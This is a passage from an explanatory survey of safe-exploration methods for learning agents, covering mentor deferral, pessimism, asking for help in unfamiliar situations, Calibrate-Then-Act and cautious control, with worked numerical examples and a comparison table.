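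Li, Littman and Walsh set out a strict form of this in 2008, called "Knows What It Knows". For each case, the learner must either predict accurately or answer "I don't know", and it sees the outcome only when it gives that answer. If the correct rule is on a known list of exact rules, the learner can predict whenever all the rules that still fit the evidence agree. Each time they disagree, the outcome eliminates at least one of them. With 20 candidate rules, the learner answers "I don't know" at most 19 times, however many cases there are.

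The learner needs many more requests when outcomes are random. Estimating a single unknown probability to within five percentage points with 95% confidence takes 738 observations under a standard bound. The framework assumes that the outcome is available whenever the learner asks and that the true rule is on the list. If the true rule is missing, the remaining rules can all give the same wrong answer, and the learner will not ask.

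Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) deals with actions that can lead into traps. The agent can hand any step to an adviser. The true environment must be one of a finite number of environments, each with a finite number of situations. According to Plaut and colleagues, the adviser must take only safe actions and must have some chance of taking the best one. The agent takes an action in a situation only if it has seen the adviser take it there.

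Under these assumptions, as the agent gives more weight to the distant future, its average loss compared with the best possible behaviour approaches zero. It can therefore outperform its adviser by repeating the adviser's best choices and dropping the rest. But if the adviser makes the best choice in some situation only 1% of the time, the agent will need an average of 100 demonstrations there to see it once. In a finite world, the agent can eventually ask for help in every situation, but Kosoy's bound on the loss grows in proportion to the number of situations, so it is much less useful for an agent that rarely meets exactly the same situation twice.

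Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, also from 2020, can handle a much wider range of environments. It keeps a set of plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the worst result that any of them predicts. Such an agent would rarely explore by itself, so it sometimes defers to a mentor. Its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, and the probability that it defers falls to zero. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it is also very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before. The mentor has to be trustworthy, because anything the mentor has already done no longer counts as new. Plaut and colleagues add that the reward guarantee compares the agent with a mentor starting from the situation the agent has reached, so it does not count losses from earlier mistakes.

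Cohen, Catt and Hutter respond to their own theorem by proposing Mentee, an agent that acts on its average beliefs rather than pessimistic ones. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more by deferring. It can gain only a finite amount of information, so the probability that it defers falls to zero, while its performance eventually at least matches the mentor's. Because it explores by deferring, its exploration is as safe as the mentor, but when it acts by itself it may still misjudge an unfamiliar situation and cause a disaster.

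Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a simulated grid of 100 squares, about a fifth of which were traps. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points at every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps and scored higher than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. So a mentor who knows only what to avoid can be enough, at least in a world this small.

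#### Asking in unfamiliar situations

The agents described so far either need a finite world or have to weigh a vast number of possible worlds. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) use a simpler test, which is whether the current situation resembles one where the mentor has already given advice.

The aim is to limit the total chance of catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. Small risks add up over many steps, so a low average risk is not enough. The agent never observes how risky a step is and learns only from what the mentor would do.

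The key assumption is local generalisation. Let μ(x, a) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in situation x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. For any two situations x and y,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(y))| ≤ L × distance between x and y

Advice given in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, and L limits how quickly it becomes unreliable as the situations grow more different. For example, if a doctor says that a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is harmless, a 3.1 mm spot is probably harmless too. But if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the measure of distance has to treat the two spots as different.

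Even with this assumption, the problem can't be solved in general. Plaut and colleagues divide the possible situations into many small sections and make the right action in each independent of the others. An agent that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of steps never gets advice about most sections, so it has to guess there. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the agent makes so many that catastrophe becomes almost certain in the long run, although the mentor would have avoided it completely.

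The way out is to assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. A single cut-off, such as approving every refund below some fixed amount, is an example, as long as an opponent cannot choose the amounts too precisely. The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It predicts the mentor's action from the advice it has received so far.
2. It looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor recommended that action.
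3. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks at random now and then, to keep improving its predictions.

Learning keeps the number of wrong predictions low, and the distance check limits how dangerous each one can be. As the planned number of steps grows, the agent's total chance of catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps in which the agent asks for help falls toward zero.

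The share of steps on which the agent makes a request can fall very slowly. If n numbers describe each situation, the 2024 bound on requests over T steps grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithms. The 2025 paper improves this to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). These rates give the following shares for a million steps, but only the trend is meaningful because the full bounds also include unknown constants.

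| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with a request, 2024 rate | Share of steps with a request, 2025 rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 5 | 53% | 32% |
| 20 | 85% | 72% |

These are upper limits for the worst case, so an agent may need much less help in practice. But they give little reason to expect that an agent in a complicated setting will soon become independent.

The 2025 paper also extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning rewards. The guarantee covers worlds with endless situations and irreversible actions, where the agent gets only one attempt. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same place and then acts independently, so falling into a trap early counts fully against the agent. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's average loss per step compared with the mentor and the rate at which it asks the mentor for help both approach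 zero.

This does not contradict the theorem on destruction, because the agent never tries everything. It copies what the mentor would do and is not guaranteed to do better. If the mentor is careless, the agent may be careless too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if a task has no mentor who is nearly always safe, it may be better not to use an agent for it.

### Looking before acting

An agent can often reduce its uncertainty by looking something up or running a test. This is also exploration, but its main downside is the time or money it takes. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies when a language-model agent should keep looking and when it should commit.

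In the simplest task, one of several boxes contains a prize. The agent can commit to a box or first open one to check it, and each check multiplies the final reward by γ (gamma). The best rule is to keep checking the most likely box until some box has a probability above γ, then commit to that box. Suppose γ is 0.8 and three boxes have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Committing immediately earns an average of 0.5. Under the rule, the agent finds the prize in the first box half the time and earns 0.8. Otherwise it checks a second box, after which it knows where the prize is and earns 0.64. The average is 0.72.

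A similar rule tells an agent when to search for information before it answers a question. It should search if

chance of being right after searching × γ ≥ chance of being right now

If searching would make the agent right 70% of the time and γ is 0.9, the agent should answer directly only when it is more than 63% confident.

Ding and colleagues found that agents did not apply such rules reliably, even after reinforcement learning. But a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, could follow the best policy for the boxes when its prompt stated the probabilities. Their method therefore estimates the probabilities separately and gives them to the agent. For factual questions, it uses past results to remap the model's stated confidence. This cut the calibration error from 0.618 to 0.029. For a programming task, a small separate model predicts a data file's format from its name, and the agent decides whether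 to test the prediction before using it. Agents given these estimates traded off cost and accuracy better than agents without them, and improved more with further training on the task.

The estimates still need discrimination, since an agent given the same probability for every question would search every time or never.

In these tasks a wrong answer earns nothing, but a gate usually has to account for harm. Suppose a programming agent gains 1 point if its change works and loses 3 if it fails, and can give up 0.2 points to run a test that shows whether the change works. If p is the chance that it works, releasing it immediately is worth 4p − 3 on average, and testing first is worth p − 0.2, because the agent can discard a change that fails. The agent should release the change untested only if p is above about 93%, test it if p is between 20% and 93%, and otherwise drop it. If the agent lost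 no points for a failed change, releasing it untested would always be better than testing it.

### Starting with small actions

If an agent can learn only by acting, it can often start small. The incompetent negotiator from the previous section lost about 8% of the stake over 80 deals before the gate excluded it. With deals a tenth of the size, it would have lost about 0.8% and provided the same evidence of its success rate.

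*Message passing-based inference in an autoregressive active inference agent* (Kouw, Nisslbeck and Nuijten, 2025) describes a controller that behaves this way without a separate rule about size. The controller must learn how a simulated robot responds to commands while steering it towards a target. It scores each possible command on the robot's predicted distance from the target, the uncertainty of that prediction, and how much it would learn from the result. Uncertainty counts both for and against a command, since a surprising result is informative but may also leave the robot far from the target. The target was very precise, which probably explains why the controller acted cautiously at first.

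Kouw and colleagues compared the cautious controller with one that learned in the same way but considered only the distance to the target and the size of the command. In ten runs of 1,000 simulated seconds, the comparison controller used full power throughout and usually reached the target first, but then had trouble stopping on it. The cautious controller began with very small commands and increased them as its predictions improved. It arrived later but settled closer to the target, because it had learned more about the robot on the way.

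The test shows that a cautious start can improve learning, but it doesn't show that one prevents accidents, because the robot had no obstacles to hit. The robot's response was also proportional to the command, so small commands were a good guide to large ones. Financial markets don't respond proportionally because large orders move the price, so a gate that raises a trading agent's limit in steps needs new evidence at each step.

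### What each method needs

| Method | What must be recoverable | What must be known in advance | Who must help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random opening | Every single trial | How often the gate may open | Nobody |
| Conservative bandits | Losses within the budget | A default that earns a reward, and the worst a trial can do | Nobody |
| High-confidence policy improvement | The occasional mistaken change | Records that include the new policy's actions, and how likely each was | Nobody |
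| "Knows What It Knows" | Nothing, if the learner waits for the answer | A set of rules that contains the true one | A source of correct answers |
| Delegative learning | Nothing, if the adviser is safe | A finite list of finite worlds | An adviser who is always safe and sometimes makes the best choice |
| Pessimistic agent and Mentee | Mistakes the agent makes by itself, which are rarer with pessimism | A set of models that contains the true world | A trusted mentor |
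| Asking in unfamiliar situations | Nothing, apart from a small remaining risk | The class of the mentor's policies, and which situations are alike | A mentor who is nearly always safe |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | The act of looking | The cost of looking, and realistic chances of success | Nobody |
| Small first actions | The small actions | That small actions are a guide to larger ones | Nobody |

A designer can combine several methods of limiting risk. For example, a risk budget requires a known worst-case loss, which an authority ceiling can supply. Suppose a company earns $10,000 a month from standard contracts and will risk 10% of that, or $1,000, to let an agent negotiate additional ones. If a ceiling limits the loss on each trial to $250, the company can afford four trials a month even if all of them fail.

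At that pace, it would take three years to complete the 149 deals needed to tell an agent that succeeds 65% of the time from one that succeeds 55% of the time, and 12 years to complete the 583 needed to show that the better agent beats the break-even rate. Successful trials would shorten the wait by adding to the budget. A lower ceiling would also shorten it, provided that smaller deals were still a fair test.
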